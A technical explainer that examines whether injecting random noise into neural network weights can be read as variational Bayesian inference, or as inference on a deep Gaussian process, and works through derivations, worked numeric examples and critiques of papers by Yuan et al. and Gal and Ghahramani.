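# Can random noise in neural network weights be read as Bayesian inference?

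## What are weight noise, Bayesian inference and a deep Gaussian process?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the outputs come close to known examples. An ordinary network gives one output per input, with no indication of how far to trust it. Weight noise is an easy way to get several. The programmer adds random values to the weights, or multiplies the weights by random values, and draws new values for each forward pass (each run of an input through the network). Repeated passes on the same input give slightly different predictions, and their spread might serve as a measure of the network's uncertainty.

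Yuan, Li and Kuruoglu (2025) claim in *Uncertainty Quantification With Noise Injection in Neural Networks* that injecting noise into the weights "is equivalent to Bayesian inference on a deep Gaussian process". Bayesian inference is the standard procedure for updating probabilities using data, so if the claim holds, the spread of the noisy outputs has a precise meaning. Their method, Monte Carlo Noise Injection (MCNI), adds noise during both training and prediction. It takes the mean of the noisy outputs as the prediction and their variance as the uncertainty. The argument extends the one Gal and Ghahramani (2015) made in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* for dropout, a common training technique that randomly switches off units of the network.

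### Three kinds of noise in a small network

A network with one layer of hidden units is enough to show what differs between these methods. In the notation that both papers use, it computes

ŷ = σ(xW₁ + b)W₂

Here x is a row of Q input numbers, W₁ is a Q × K table of weights from the inputs to K hidden units, b is a row of K offsets (biases), and W₂ is a K × D table of weights from the hidden units to D outputs. The nonlinear function σ is applied to each hidden value separately. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Row k of W₂ holds all the weights from hidden unit k to the outputs.

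Additive noise gives every weight its own random shift:

ŷ = σ(x(W₁ + Z₁) + b)(W₂ + Z₂)

The entries of Z₁ and Z₂ are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and standard deviation s, the noise size. Each layer may have its own s, and one version of MCNI also adjusts the noise of each weight during training. Weights of 2 and 0.02 get noise of the same typical size if they share s.

Multiplicative noise scales with the size of the weight. *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (Kingma, Salimans and Welling, 2015) studies the Gaussian case, where a weight w becomes w(1 + √α·ε) and ε is drawn from a standard Gaussian. The standard deviation of the noisy weight is then √α·|w|. With α = 0.25, a weight of 2 moves by about 1, a weight of 0.02 moves by about 0.01, and a weight of zero does not move.

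Dropout also multiplies, but by 0 or 1, and a whole row of weights shares the same draw:

ŷ = σ(x(z₁W₁) + b)(z₂W₂)

In this formula z₁ and z₂ are diagonal matrices with random zeros and ones on the diagonal. A zero in position k of z₂ sets row k of W₂ to zero, which removes hidden unit k for that pass. MC dropout keeps drawing random zeros and ones at prediction time and uses the spread of the outputs as a measure of uncertainty. Because all the weights in a row share one random number, dropout needs far fewer of them than independent noise does. In a network with 10 inputs, 50 hidden units and one output, dropout takes 60 random numbers per pass and independent noise takes 550. The shared number doesn't have to be zero or one. Kingma and colleagues also consider a version in which all the weights in a row are multiplied by the same Gaussian random number.

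### What the spread would have to measure

Suppose a commuter who is new to town wants to predict how long tomorrow's bus ride will take. Traffic makes rides vary around their average with a standard deviation of 4 minutes, and the commuter starts with no opinion about what that average is. After 4 rides, the commuter's estimate of the average has an error of about 2 minutes (4 divided by √4), and after 400 rides, about 0.2 minutes. The variance of the prediction for tomorrow is the variance from traffic plus the variance of the estimate, which is 16 + 4 = 20 after 4 rides and 16 + 0.04 = 16.04 after 400.

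The 16 is observation noise, which is randomness in the data themselves, and taking more rides doesn't reduce it. Its inverse, 1/16, is the precision, τ. The part that falls from 4 to 0.04 is model uncertainty, which comes from having limited data. A network has many unknown weights instead of one unknown average, but the sum has the same form. Gal and Ghahramani estimate the variance of a prediction as 1/τ plus the variance of the noisy passes. On that reading, the weight noise represents only model uncertainty.

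Model uncertainty should also depend on the input. After four hundred weekday rides, the commuter still knows little about the Sunday service. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a network trained on a sine curve between −π and π. Outside that range, its predictions are wrong and its stated uncertainty is wider.

Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the division into two parts a modelling convention, because the same variation can fall in either part depending on the model and its inputs. For example, if the commuter starts to record the hour of departure, some of the 16 becomes predictable.

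### Prior, posterior and the ELBO

Bayesian inference on a network starts from a prior, p(w), a probability distribution over the weights before any data arrive. The usual choice is an independent Gaussian for each weight, with mean zero and standard deviation s₀. The likelihood, p(D | w), is the probability of the observed data D under a given setting of the weights. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior:

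p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

For regression with Gaussian observation noise, the logarithm of the likelihood is −(τ/2) Σₙ ‖yₙ − ŷₙ‖² plus a constant, so minimizing squared error, the ordinary training loss, maximizes the likelihood. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) points out that a Gaussian prior on the weights gives weight decay, a training penalty proportional to the sum of squared weights. Training with squared error and weight decay can therefore be read as a Bayesian search for the single most probable setting of the weights. Because a single setting has no spread, any claim that weight noise is Bayesian has to be about the rest of the posterior.

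The rest matters because a Bayesian prediction averages over every setting of the weights, each in proportion to its posterior probability. For a new input x′ the predictive distribution is

p(y′ | x′, D) = ∫ p(y′ | x′, w) p(w | D) dw

A Bayesian neural network has a prior and a posterior over its weights instead of a single value for each weight. Nobody can compute this posterior exactly. It depends on p(D), an integral over all the weights that has no closed form for a deep network, according to a tutorial by RBC Borealis, a Canadian bank's research institute.

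One way round this is to draw samples with a Markov chain, a random walk whose samples come to follow the posterior if it runs long enough. This can be slow. In a 2022 talk, *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*, the statistician Radford Neal reported that 500 iterations on an image-recognition network with 239,370 parameters took 11 days on one graphics processor.

Variational inference is faster. It replaces the posterior by the closest member of some simpler family of distributions. The stand-in is the variational distribution, q(w), and closeness means a small KL divergence, the average under q of log q(w) − log p(w | D). This is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It contains the unknown posterior, so nobody can minimise it directly, but an identity that Kingma and colleagues use gets round the difficulty:

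log p(D) = ELBO + KL(q ‖ p(w | D))

ELBO = E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ p(w))

The left side of the first line does not depend on q, so raising the ELBO (evidence lower bound) lowers the distance from q to the posterior by the same amount. The ELBO is the expected fit to the data when the weights come from q, minus the divergence of q from the prior, and both terms can be calculated or estimated.

When q and the prior are both Gaussian, standard algebra gives that last divergence exactly. For one weight with mean m and standard deviation s under q, and mean m₀ and standard deviation s₀ under the prior,

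KL = ln(s₀/s) + (s² + (m − m₀)²)/(2s₀²) − ½

If q treats all the weights as independent (the mean-field assumption), the total divergence is the sum of the divergences for the individual weights. With a prior mean of zero, the term m²/(2s₀²) is weight decay again. The logarithm, which weight decay lacks, adds ln s to the ELBO. This is an entropy term that rewards a wide q and penalizes very small noise. For m = 0.5 and s₀ = 1, the divergence is 1.93 at s = 0.1 and 4.23 at s = 0.01, and it goes to infinity as s goes to zero. If the programmer fixes s, the logarithm is constant, so leaving it out of the loss doesn't affect training.

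### Gaussian processes, plain and deep

The 2025 claim is about a deep Gaussian process, which is a distribution over functions, defined without reference to weights. Neal (1994) gives a reason to look at functions, which is that a prior over weights has no direct meaning and matters only through the prior it implies over the functions the network can compute.

A Gaussian process is the simplest useful distribution over functions. At any finite set of inputs, the function's values are jointly Gaussian. A mean function, usually zero, and a covariance function k(x, x′) specify the process completely. The covariance function measures how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. A common choice is exp(−(x − x′)²/(2l²)), which decays with distance at a rate set by the length-scale l.

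For regression, the posterior of a Gaussian process is available exactly. After one observation at x₁, with observation noise of variance 1/τ, the variance of the function at x is

k(x, x) − k(x, x₁)² / (k(x₁, x₁) + 1/τ)

With l = 1 and 1/τ = 0.1, the variance is 1 everywhere before the observation. Afterwards it is 0.09 at x₁, 0.29 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.98 at a distance of 2, where the observation has almost no effect. People want a network's uncertainty to behave the same way, low near the data and high far from it. The time needed for the exact calculation grows with the cube of the number of data points.

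A deep Gaussian process puts one such process after another. In the model of Damianou and Lawrence (2012), in *Deep Gaussian Processes*, the output of the first becomes the input of the next:

h = f₁(x) + ε₁,  y = f₂(h) + ε₂

Both f₁ and f₂ are draws from Gaussian processes, and ε₁ and ε₂ are Gaussian noise. The composition is in general not a Gaussian process, because the inputs to f₂ are random and enter its covariance nonlinearly. The posterior can therefore no longer be computed exactly, so Damianou and Lawrence approximated it with their own variational method. On 150 images of digits, they found that the variational bound was highest for the five-layer model, the deepest they tried.

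*Priors for Infinite Networks* (Neal, 1996) shows that a network with one hidden layer and an independent prior on its weights can converge to a Gaussian process as the number of hidden units, K, grows. Each output is a sum of K terms, one per hidden unit, which are independent and identically distributed under the prior. If the terms have finite variance and the prior variance of the output weights shrinks as 1/K, the central limit theorem makes the sum Gaussian in the limit. By the same argument, the outputs for any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian, which is the defining property of a Gaussian process. Heavy-tailed priors such as the Cauchy distribution lead to other limits.

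Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, extended the result to many layers by letting the widths go to infinity one layer after another. Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018), in *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, proved it for layers whose widths grow together. They also sampled finite Bayesian networks with long Markov chains and found that these closely agreed with the matching Gaussian processes on five of six datasets.

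The limit in these theorems is a plain Gaussian process, however many layers the network has. Yuan and colleagues quote the theorem correctly, but in their list of contributions they write that a Bayesian network converges to a *deep* Gaussian process as its width becomes infinite. That limit requires a different architecture. *Wide Neural Networks with Bottlenecks are Deep Gaussian Processes* (2020) shows that when some hidden layers stay narrow while the others widen, the limit is a composition of Gaussian processes.

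A more basic gap is that the wide-network theorem describes random networks before they are trained on any data, while weight noise varies the weights around values that training has already chosen. The resulting distribution is supposed to approximate the posterior. A theorem about the prior can't establish that, so the Bayesian reading has to rest on the variational argument.

### Two claims in one word

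"Equivalent to Bayesian inference" can mean that training with noise optimises a valid variational objective, i.e. that the training loss is the negative ELBO, up to constants, for some prior, likelihood and family of distributions q. It can also mean that the learned q resembles the posterior, so that the spread of the predictions is about as wide as the data warrant. People who use the method to decide when to trust a prediction need the second kind of equivalence, and proving the first does not establish it.

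For example, suppose the true posterior of a single weight is Gaussian with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, and the programmer has fixed the noise size at 0.1. Variational inference can then choose only the mean of q. It correctly chooses 2, which leaves a divergence of 1.13 from the posterior, the smallest possible with this noise size. The optimisation has succeeded completely, even though the spread of q is five times too narrow. It would also succeed with the noise size fixed at 2.5, which would make the spread five times too wide.

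Real posteriors are much further from simple families than this one. In the 2022 talk, Neal judged that a variational approximation with a Gaussian or similar q was unlikely to capture a network's true posterior well. Gillis and Trappenberg draw on experiments that used very long Markov chains as a reference, and report that approximations that take little compute often differ substantially from that reference. This difference can't be detected from the training loss, because the distance from q to the posterior is log p(D) minus the ELBO, and nobody can compute log p(D).

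## When is training with weight noise the same as variational inference?

The claim about the training objective is easier to prove than the claim about the posterior. The proof for a finite network takes a few lines of algebra and doesn't require a Gaussian process.

### From the noisy loss to the ELBO

The network's weights and biases form a list, w, with J entries. Training adjusts a list of means, m, and each forward pass adds fresh, independent Gaussian noise, z, to each entry, with standard deviation fixed at s. The network therefore uses weights w = m + z, which follow a Gaussian distribution, q, centred on m with variance s² for every weight. Variational inference within this family can change the mean of q but not its width.

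Suppose the prior on every weight is a standard normal, with mean zero and standard deviation 1. Adding up the divergence between two Gaussians over all J weights gives

KL(q ‖ p(w)) = ½‖m‖² + J(s²/2 − ln s − ½)

where ‖m‖² is the sum of the squared means. The second term doesn't contain m, and m is the only thing that training changes. The prior therefore affects training only through half the squared norm of the means.

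The other part of the ELBO is the expected log-likelihood. With Gaussian observation noise of precision τ, it equals −(τ/2) times the expected sum of squared errors, plus a constant. Subtract the KL divergence, flip the sign and divide by τN, where N is the number of training examples. None of this moves the optimum, and the result is

−ELBO/(τN) = (1/2N) E_z Σₙ ‖yₙ − f(xₙ; m + z)‖² + (1/(2τN)) ‖m‖² + constant

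Here f(x; w) is the output of the network, and E_z is the average over the noise. The right side is the squared-error loss of the noisy network plus weight decay of strength

λ = 1/(2τN)

so anyone who minimises the noisy squared error with this decay is maximising an ELBO. Gal and Ghahramani derived λ = p/(2τN) for dropout, where p is the probability of keeping a unit. Setting p = 1 gives the formula for additive noise.

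The formula can also be used to calculate the precision from λ. With 1,000 training examples and λ = 0.0001, the precision is τ = 1/(2 × 0.0001 × 1,000) = 5. The observation noise then has a variance of 0.2 and a standard deviation of about 0.45 in the units of the output. A programmer who picked λ only because it gave a low validation error has therefore implicitly made an assumption about how noisy the data are.

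The conversion is easy to get wrong. N is the size of the whole dataset, even when each training step uses a batch of 32 examples. Using 32 in the formula instead of 1,000 makes the decay about 31 times too strong. If the loss is the plain mean squared error, without the factor of one half, the matching decay is 1/(τN), and λ = 0.0001 means τ = 10. The decay also depends on the prior standard deviation s₀. It is 1/(2τNs₀²) with the factor of one half in the loss, so a given λ and N determine only the product τs₀². For example, λ = 0.0001 fits both s₀ = 1 with τ = 5 and s₀ = 0.1 with τ = 500. Gal and Ghahramani express the width of the prior as a length-scale l, equal to 1/s₀, which the user chooses according to how fast they expect the function to vary.

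Classification works the same way, but without τ, when the loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative log-likelihood of the observed labels. A standard normal prior requires λ = 1/(2N), or 0.0005 for 1,000 examples, and any other decay corresponds to a wider or narrower prior.

In practice, training estimates the average over z from a single draw. Each step draws one z, calculates the ordinary gradient of the loss at m + z and uses it to update m. Because the distribution of z doesn't depend on m, the gradient of the average loss equals the average of the gradients, so the one-draw gradient is correct on average. Each training example can also have its own draw, since the expected log-likelihood of the dataset is a sum with one expectation per example. Applying the decay to the noisy weights instead of the means makes no difference on average, because the expected squared norm of m + z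 is ‖m‖² + Js², which differs from ‖m‖² only by a constant.

The noise changes which m is best. For example, suppose only the output weights are noisy, and let h_k be the value of hidden unit k. The noise then adds s² Σ_k h_k² to the expected squared error of each output, so training keeps the hidden values small. More generally, training tends toward values of m at which small changes in the weights have little effect on the outputs. This is one reason people used weight noise long before they wanted uncertainty estimates.

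### Noise that is not Gaussian

The squared norm in the loss comes from the Gaussian prior, and the shape of the noise has little to do with it. To see this, let z have any fixed probability density with mean zero, and write H for its entropy. The divergence from a standard normal prior is

KL(q ‖ p(w)) = ½‖m‖² + ½E‖z‖² − H + (J/2) ln 2π

Again only the first term contains m. If the noise has finite variance and finite entropy, the other terms are finite constants, and the matching weight decay is 1/(2τN) as before. Uniform noise qualifies, and so does noise that is correlated between weights. The choice does affect the value of the ELBO. At equal variance, uniform noise has lower entropy than Gaussian noise, which makes the divergence larger by 0.18 nats per weight. (A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.)

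A different prior changes the penalty. Blundell and colleagues note that a Laplace prior on a single setting of the weights gives a penalty on their absolute values. With noise, the penalty becomes the average of |m + z| over the noise z. This average is close to |m| when the weight is much larger than the noise but is rounded off near zero, so the usual absolute-value penalty on m is only approximately right. The Gaussian prior is convenient because the average of (m + z)² splits exactly into a term that depends on m and a term that depends only on the noise.

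Both conditions on the noise are necessary. Suppose the noise is either +0.05 or −0.05, each with probability one half. Its variance is finite, and the training program runs without errors. But q puts all its probability on a finite set of points, to which the prior gives probability zero, so its divergence from the prior is infinite and the ELBO is minus infinity for every m.

Infinite variance causes a different problem, which matters because Yuan and colleagues plan to study non-Gaussian noise next. Their plan is motivated by their earlier results with alpha-stable noise, which is drawn from a family of distributions whose parameter α controls how often extreme values occur. The family includes the Gaussian at α = 2 and the Cauchy at α = 1, and the variance is infinite whenever α is below 2. In *Robustness Enhancement in Neural Networks with Alpha-Stable Training Noise*, Yuan, Li and Kuruoğlu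 (2023) added such noise to the training data and found that it protected networks better than Gaussian noise did, especially against corruption that comes in sudden spikes.

That result doesn't carry over to a variational argument about weights. If z has infinite variance, E‖z‖² is infinite, and so is the divergence from a Gaussian prior for any m. With a linear output layer, the expected squared error is also infinite. The problem would not be visible during training, because every draw and every printed loss is finite, even though the averages never converge.

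One fix is to truncate the noise, which makes the variance finite again. (In the 2023 image experiments, the noisy pixel values were already confined to the range from 0 to 1.) Another is to use a prior that also has heavy tails. For Cauchy noise of width γ and a Cauchy prior of width 1, the divergence for one weight is ln[((1 + γ)² + m²)/(4γ)], which is finite. But this penalty grows only logarithmically with m, so it isn't weight decay, and we would still need to replace the squared-error loss.

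### What the derivation assumes

The algebra places no condition on the depth of the network, its width or its activation function. Its conditions are all about the noise, the loss and the way predictions are made:

- The noise must not depend on m. If larger weights get larger noise, s is a function of m, the term −ln s is no longer constant, and weight decay alone is the wrong penalty.
- Every weight needs noise, including the biases. For a noiseless weight s is zero and −ln s is infinite. The programmer can escape by treating that weight as a tuning constant with no prior, but then the spread of the predictions leaves out any uncertainty about it.
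- The program has to draw fresh noise at each evaluation. If it draws z once and keeps it, training can cancel the noise by shifting m, and the outcome is one ordinary network.
- The decay has to match the prior and the observation noise, through λ = 1/(2τNs₀²). A different decay for each layer is allowed and means a different prior width for each layer.
- The loss must be a negative log-likelihood, up to scale and constants. Squared error and cross-entropy qualify. The hinge loss of support vector machines doesn't, because the exponential of minus the loss fails to sum to a constant over the possible labels.
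- Prediction must use the same noise as training and then add the observation noise.

People easily forget to add the observation noise. In the example with τ = 5, noisy passes with a standard deviation of 0.3 imply a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 1/5) = 0.54 for a new observation. If someone reports only the 0.3, real observations will fall outside the stated range far too often.

The decay condition is the easiest of these to meet, since almost any positive λ matches some combination of τ and s₀, but that combination may be implausible. For example, a λ that implies observation noise of 0.45 for data whose measurement error is known to be 0.01 still gives a valid ELBO, but for a model with an unrealistic noise level.

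### One weight, solved exactly

The smallest possible network, with a single weight w, has an exact solution to compare with. Every input is 1, so each observation is w plus Gaussian noise. Let τ = 1, let the prior on w be a standard normal, and suppose 10 observations add up to 22.

Bayes' rule gives the exact posterior here. The precisions add, 1 from the prior and 1 from each observation, so the posterior is a Gaussian with precision 11. Its mean is 22/11 = 2, and its standard deviation is 1/√11, or about 0.30.

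Now train the same network with weight noise of size s = 0.05. The matching decay is λ = 1/(2 × 1 × 10) = 0.05, and the loss is

(1/20) Σₙ (yₙ − m)² + s²/2 + 0.05m²

The noise adds only the constant s²/2. Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives 22 − 10m = m, so m = 2, which is the posterior mean. But the standard deviation of q stays at 0.05 after any number of observations, because the programmer chose it beforehand. The divergence from q to the posterior is ln(0.3015/0.05) + 0.05²/(2 × 0.3015²) − ½, or about 1.31 nats.

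Other noise sizes give the same mean and equally valid objectives:

| Noise size s | Best m | Noise term in the loss | KL from q to the posterior (nats) | Posterior probability of q's central 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 0.00005 | 2.91 | 5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 0.00125 | 1.31 | 25% |
| 0.30 | 2 | 0.045 | 0.00 | 95% |
| 1.00 | 2 | 0.5 | 3.80 | over 99.99% |

With s = 0.05, the central 95% interval of q runs from 1.90 to 2.10, but under the exact posterior the weight has only a 25% chance of lying in it. The training loss falls steadily as s shrinks, so a programmer who chose s by minimizing that loss would choose zero. The ELBO is highest at s = 0.30 only because it includes the entropy term, ln s, which the training loss omits.

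The error is also hard to see in predictions of new observations. The exact predictive standard deviation is √(1 + 1/11) = 1.04, and the noisy network with s = 0.05 gives √(1 + 0.0025) = 1.00. Observation noise makes up nearly all of both. Checking only how often new observations fall inside the predicted intervals would barely reveal that the model uncertainty is six times too small.

### From description length to learned noise

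The idea of treating noisy weights this way began with Hinton and van Camp's 1993 paper *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, which imagines a sender who knows the inputs and the correct outputs, and a receiver who knows only the inputs. The sender trains a network and transmits its weights and errors, from which the receiver can reconstruct the outputs. The best network is the one that makes the whole message shortest. If the sender encodes both the errors and the weights with Gaussian codes of fixed precision, the message length is the squared error plus a multiple of the sum of squared weights, which is the objective used in ordinary weight decay.

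Hinton and van Camp thought this wasteful, because it uses the same precision for every weight, when many weights can vary a good deal without much harm to the predictions. They therefore gave each weight a Gaussian distribution and let the sender pick a value from it at random. The sender still transmits a precise number, but the "bits back" argument explains how this scheme saves bits. Once the receiver has the correct outputs, it can run the same learning algorithm, recover the distribution q and work out which random bits the sender used to pick the value. Those bits could have carried another message, so they are subtracted from the length of this one.

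For example, if a weight has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1 under q, and its prior is a standard normal, sending a sampled value to the nearest 0.001 takes 11.5 bits on average. The coding scheme recovers 8.7 of these bits, so the net length is 2.8 bits, or 1.93 nats, the same as the KL divergence worked out earlier for this weight. A finer grid would increase the bits sent and the bits recovered by the same amount. The expected length of the full message is the negative ELBO, up to a constant. *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004) traces the scheme further back, to Wallace in 1990.

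Hinton and van Camp already adjusted the size of the noise during training. Their method calculated the expected squared error exactly, using tables for the hidden units, but this worked only for networks with one hidden layer and linear outputs. They also fitted the mean and variance of the prior to the data, and admitted that this was "a funny kind of prior".

*Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* (Graves, 2011) replaced exact calculation with sampling of the weights, which made the method usable for almost any network. The paper explicitly states that if the variances of a Gaussian q are fixed and training adjusts only the means, this sampling is the same as adding zero-mean Gaussian noise of fixed variance to the weights. With a uniform prior, no weight decay is needed.

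Graves also compared fixed and learned noise on a speech-recognition network with 139,536 weights. The network got 27.1% of phonemes (the basic sounds of speech) wrong with ordinary training and 27.4% wrong with weight decay but no noise. Weight noise of size 0.075 with a uniform prior reduced the error to 25.4%. A Gaussian prior fitted during training gave 24.7%, and learning the noise size of each weight gave 23.8%. The two best methods had a small advantage because they needed no early stopping, so their training data could include the 184 recordings used for validation with the other methods.

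The message lengths differed much more than the error rates. With the fitted Gaussian prior, the network compressed the training transcriptions to 54% of the length of a simple uniform code when the noise was fixed, and to 29% when it was learned. Since the message length is the negative ELBO, fixing the noise size made the ELBO much worse, even though it raised the error rate by less than one percentage point. These results did not test the noise as a measure of uncertainty, because Graves switched it off at prediction time and used the mean weights. This worked well for recognising phonemes but left no spread in the predictions to interpret.

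Graves needed the second derivative of the loss with respect to each weight to learn the noise sizes, and approximated it with the square of the first derivative. This approximation is exact only when the network models the data perfectly. Bayes by Backprop, the method of Blundell and colleagues, doesn't need it. It writes each weight as m + sε, where ε is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and differentiates through that expression. The gradient for m is then the usual gradient at the noisy weight, and the gradient for s is that gradient multiplied by ε, plus the contributions of the prior and the entropy term. To keep s positive, the method sets s = ln(1 + e^ρ) and adjusts ρ.

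In the one-weight network, the entropy term keeps s from shrinking to zero. As a function of s, the negative ELBO is 5.5s² − ln s plus a constant, and its slope is 11s − 1/s. At s = 0.05, the data and the prior contribute 0.55 to the slope, which pushes s down, and the entropy term contributes −20, which pushes it up. The two contributions cancel at s = 1/√11, the exact posterior standard deviation. Learned noise therefore matches the posterior exactly when there is one weight and the posterior is Gaussian, but this is not guaranteed in a network with many interacting weights.

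Blundell and colleagues also dropped the requirement that the KL divergence have a formula. They estimated it from the same random draws as the loss, so the prior no longer had to be Gaussian. They chose a mixture of a wide and a narrow Gaussian, which pulls many weights close to zero but lets a few grow large. The penalty from this prior isn't weight decay. Unlike Graves, they kept the prior fixed during training, because fitting it gave worse results. A prior has few parameters and adapts quickly, so it tended to fit the poor weights at the start of training and then keep the weights near those values. Learning the noise requires a second parameter for every weight, and Gillis and Trappenberg describe the added overhead in training and prediction as significant.

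Graves published the Bayesian explanation for fixed Gaussian weight noise in 2011. The link had become familiar enough for *Log-Normal Multiplicative Dynamics for Stable Low-Precision Training of Large Networks* (2025) to mention in passing, citing Graves, that variational learning by stochastic gradients leads to noise injection. In the same year, Yuan and colleagues wrote that noise injection into weights "still lacks a Bayesian theoretical explanation". They cite Bayes by Backprop, but neither Graves nor Hinton and van Camp. Their proof adds the deep Gaussian process to Graves's explanation.

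## How does a deep Gaussian process enter the argument?

The proof for a finite network starts and ends with the network. Gal and Ghahramani instead began with a Gaussian process, simplified its covariance function enough to make it computable, and arrived at a network with a prior on its weights. Yuan and colleagues follow the same approach with a different q. With one hidden layer, most of the steps are exact, but one replaces the Gaussian process with a different model. The meaning of "equivalent" depends on that step.

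### From a covariance function to hidden units

The construction needs a covariance function that contains the network's activation function, σ. Gal and Ghahramani chose

k(x, x′) = E[σ(w·x + b) σ(w·x′ + b)]

The average is an integral over w and b, where the Q entries of w are independent standard normal variables and b follows some distribution p(b). Each draw of w and b gives a random feature, σ(w·x + b), which is a function of the input x. Two inputs have a high covariance if the random features tend to be large at both. Any function of this form is a valid covariance, because the variance it implies for a weighted sum of function values is the average of a square, so it can't be negative.

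For ReLU, the integral has a closed form. With one input and a standard normal b, the variance at x is (x² + 1)/2, so it is 0.5 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. The covariance between those two points is 0.53.

The next step replaces the integral with an average over K sampled features:

k̂(x, x′) = (1/K) Σⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ) σ(wⱼ·x′ + bⱼ)

K becomes the number of hidden units, and wⱼ and bⱼ become the incoming weights and the bias of unit j. The estimated covariance has finite rank, meaning that its values at N inputs form an N × N matrix of rank at most K, however large N is. The estimate is correct on average but noisy. At x = 0, where the exact variance is 0.5, its standard error is 0.16 with 50 features and 0.016 with 5,000.

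The output weights come from rewriting the same distribution. Let Φ be the N × K table with σ(wⱼ·xₙ + bⱼ)/√K in row n and column j. For a given set of features, the function values at the N inputs are jointly Gaussian with covariance ΦΦᵀ. Now draw a list v of K independent standard normal numbers. The product Φv is also Gaussian with mean zero, and its covariance is Φ E[vvᵀ] Φᵀ = ΦΦᵀ, so it has exactly the required distribution. Written out for one input, it is

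f(x) = (1/√K) Σⱼ vⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

This is a network with one hidden layer and output weights v. With D outputs there are D such lists of weights, which together form W₂. Gal and Ghahramani call these weights auxiliary variables because they introduced them only to rewrite the Gaussian, but the result is that the Gaussian process with covariance k̂ becomes a finite Bayesian neural network with standard normal priors on W₁ and W₂. This rewriting is exact; the model changed earlier, when K sampled features replaced the integral.

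The factor 1/√K keeps the variance of the output from growing with the number of hidden units. Most software omits it, so Gal and Ghahramani show how to move it into the prior. The output weights then have prior variance 1/K instead of 1, and their weight decay becomes K times as strong. In the earlier case with 1,000 training examples and τ = 5, a network with 50 hidden units and additive noise would need a decay of 0.0001 on the first layer and 0.005 on the second.

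### A simpler q for additive noise

The last step is to place q on all the weights and maximise the ELBO. The model is now a network with Gaussian priors, so the calculation already done for a finite network applies and again gives squared error plus weight decay. For dropout, Gal and Ghahramani gave each row of weights a mixture of two Gaussians, one centred on the learned values and one on zero, and had to approximate the divergence of this mixture from the prior.

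Yuan and colleagues adapt this q to additive noise. In the notation used here, they write the distribution of a row of weights as N(m, r²) + N(0, s²), where s is the size of the injected noise. The plus sign must mean adding two independent Gaussian variables, because adding their densities would give a total probability of 2. The sum of the variables is a single Gaussian, N(m, r² + s²). If r is 0.03 and s is 0.04, for example, each weight has a standard deviation of 0.05. The divergence from the prior then has an exact formula, so the approximation that dropout needs is unnecessary.

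The first variance, r², is left over from the dropout proof. Dropout sets weights to exactly zero, so Gal and Ghahramani had to add a little Gaussian noise to each value to obtain a density, then shrink that noise until a computer would round it away. Injected Gaussian noise already has a density, so r could be zero for the noisy weights from the start, which makes the 2025 argument cleaner in this respect than the one it extends.

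Yuan and colleagues define the same covariance k̂, with its factor 1/K, but their noisy network lacks the matching factor 1/√K. Their objective puts a decay of 1/(2τN) on both layers, which implies a prior variance of 1 for the output weights, so the network's covariance is K times k̂. With 50 hidden units, the prior variance of the function is 50 times what k̂ gives, and it grows without limit as the network widens. The objective is still a valid ELBO for the unscaled network, and a programmer who wants the intended process can use a decay of K/(2τN) on the output weights.

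### Adding a second process

To get two hidden layers, Gal and Ghahramani feed the output of one Gaussian process into the covariance of another. The first process uses K₁ sampled features, as before, and produces K₂ functions at once. At any input, the second process therefore receives a list h of K₂ numbers. Its covariance compares two such lists:

k₂(h, h′) = (1/K₂) Σᵢ E[σ(hᵢ + bᵢ) σ(h′ᵢ + bᵢ)]

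Here the average is only over the offsets b, with no new weights inside σ, because the output weights of the first process, a K₁ × K₂ table, already serve as the weights between the two hidden layers. If the second covariance had the same form as the first, the network would contain two random tables in a row with no activation function between them. Gal and Ghahramani mention this alternative and note that the product of two Gaussian tables has a complicated distribution.

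They then approximate the average over b with a single draw. A second set of auxiliary weights, W₃, connects the K₂ hidden values to the outputs. The result is an ordinary network with biases and two hidden layers. Repeating the step gives deeper networks.

A single draw contains a separate offset for each of the K₂ units. If these offsets are independent, the sum over i already averages over K₂ random values, so the approximation improves as K₂ grows. But a larger K₂ also makes the process less deep, because K₂ is the number of functions that the first process passes to the second. As K₂ grows, the sum converges to a fixed average by the law of large numbers. In that limit, the covariance of the second process no longer depends on which functions the first one produced, so the composition is a single Gaussian process.

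More draws of b would solve this at a fixed K₂. The network would then need several hidden units for each function hᵢ, with the same incoming weights but different biases. Ordinary networks don't tie their weights in this way.

### Which model the inference is about

Gal and Ghahramani wrote that a dropout network is "mathematically equivalent to an approximation" to the deep Gaussian process. Yuan and colleagues leave out the approximation when they call noise injection equivalent to Bayesian inference on a deep Gaussian process, although they call it "a Bayesian approximation" in a section heading of the same paper.

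The omission matters because the inference takes place in the finite-rank model. Two gaps separate the noisy network from the full process. Training reduces the gap between q and the finite network's posterior as far as the family of q allows, but it does not reduce the gap between that posterior and the posterior of the full process.

Before any data arrive, the finite network and the full process are quite similar, at least with one hidden layer. Averaged over the first-layer weights, the network's function values have exactly the covariance k at any width K. Their distribution has heavier tails than a Gaussian, but the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/K.

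The two models respond to data differently. In the full process, p(w) and p(b) fix the covariance function regardless of the data, and there are no first-layer weights to learn. In the finite network, the first-layer weights have a posterior, so the data change which features the network uses. Gal and Ghahramani obscure this difference in their main paper when they describe q as approximating "the posterior of the full deep GP". The posterior in their formula is over tables of weights, which the full process doesn't contain. In their appendix, they more accurately call the dependence on a finite set of variables "a modelling assumption".

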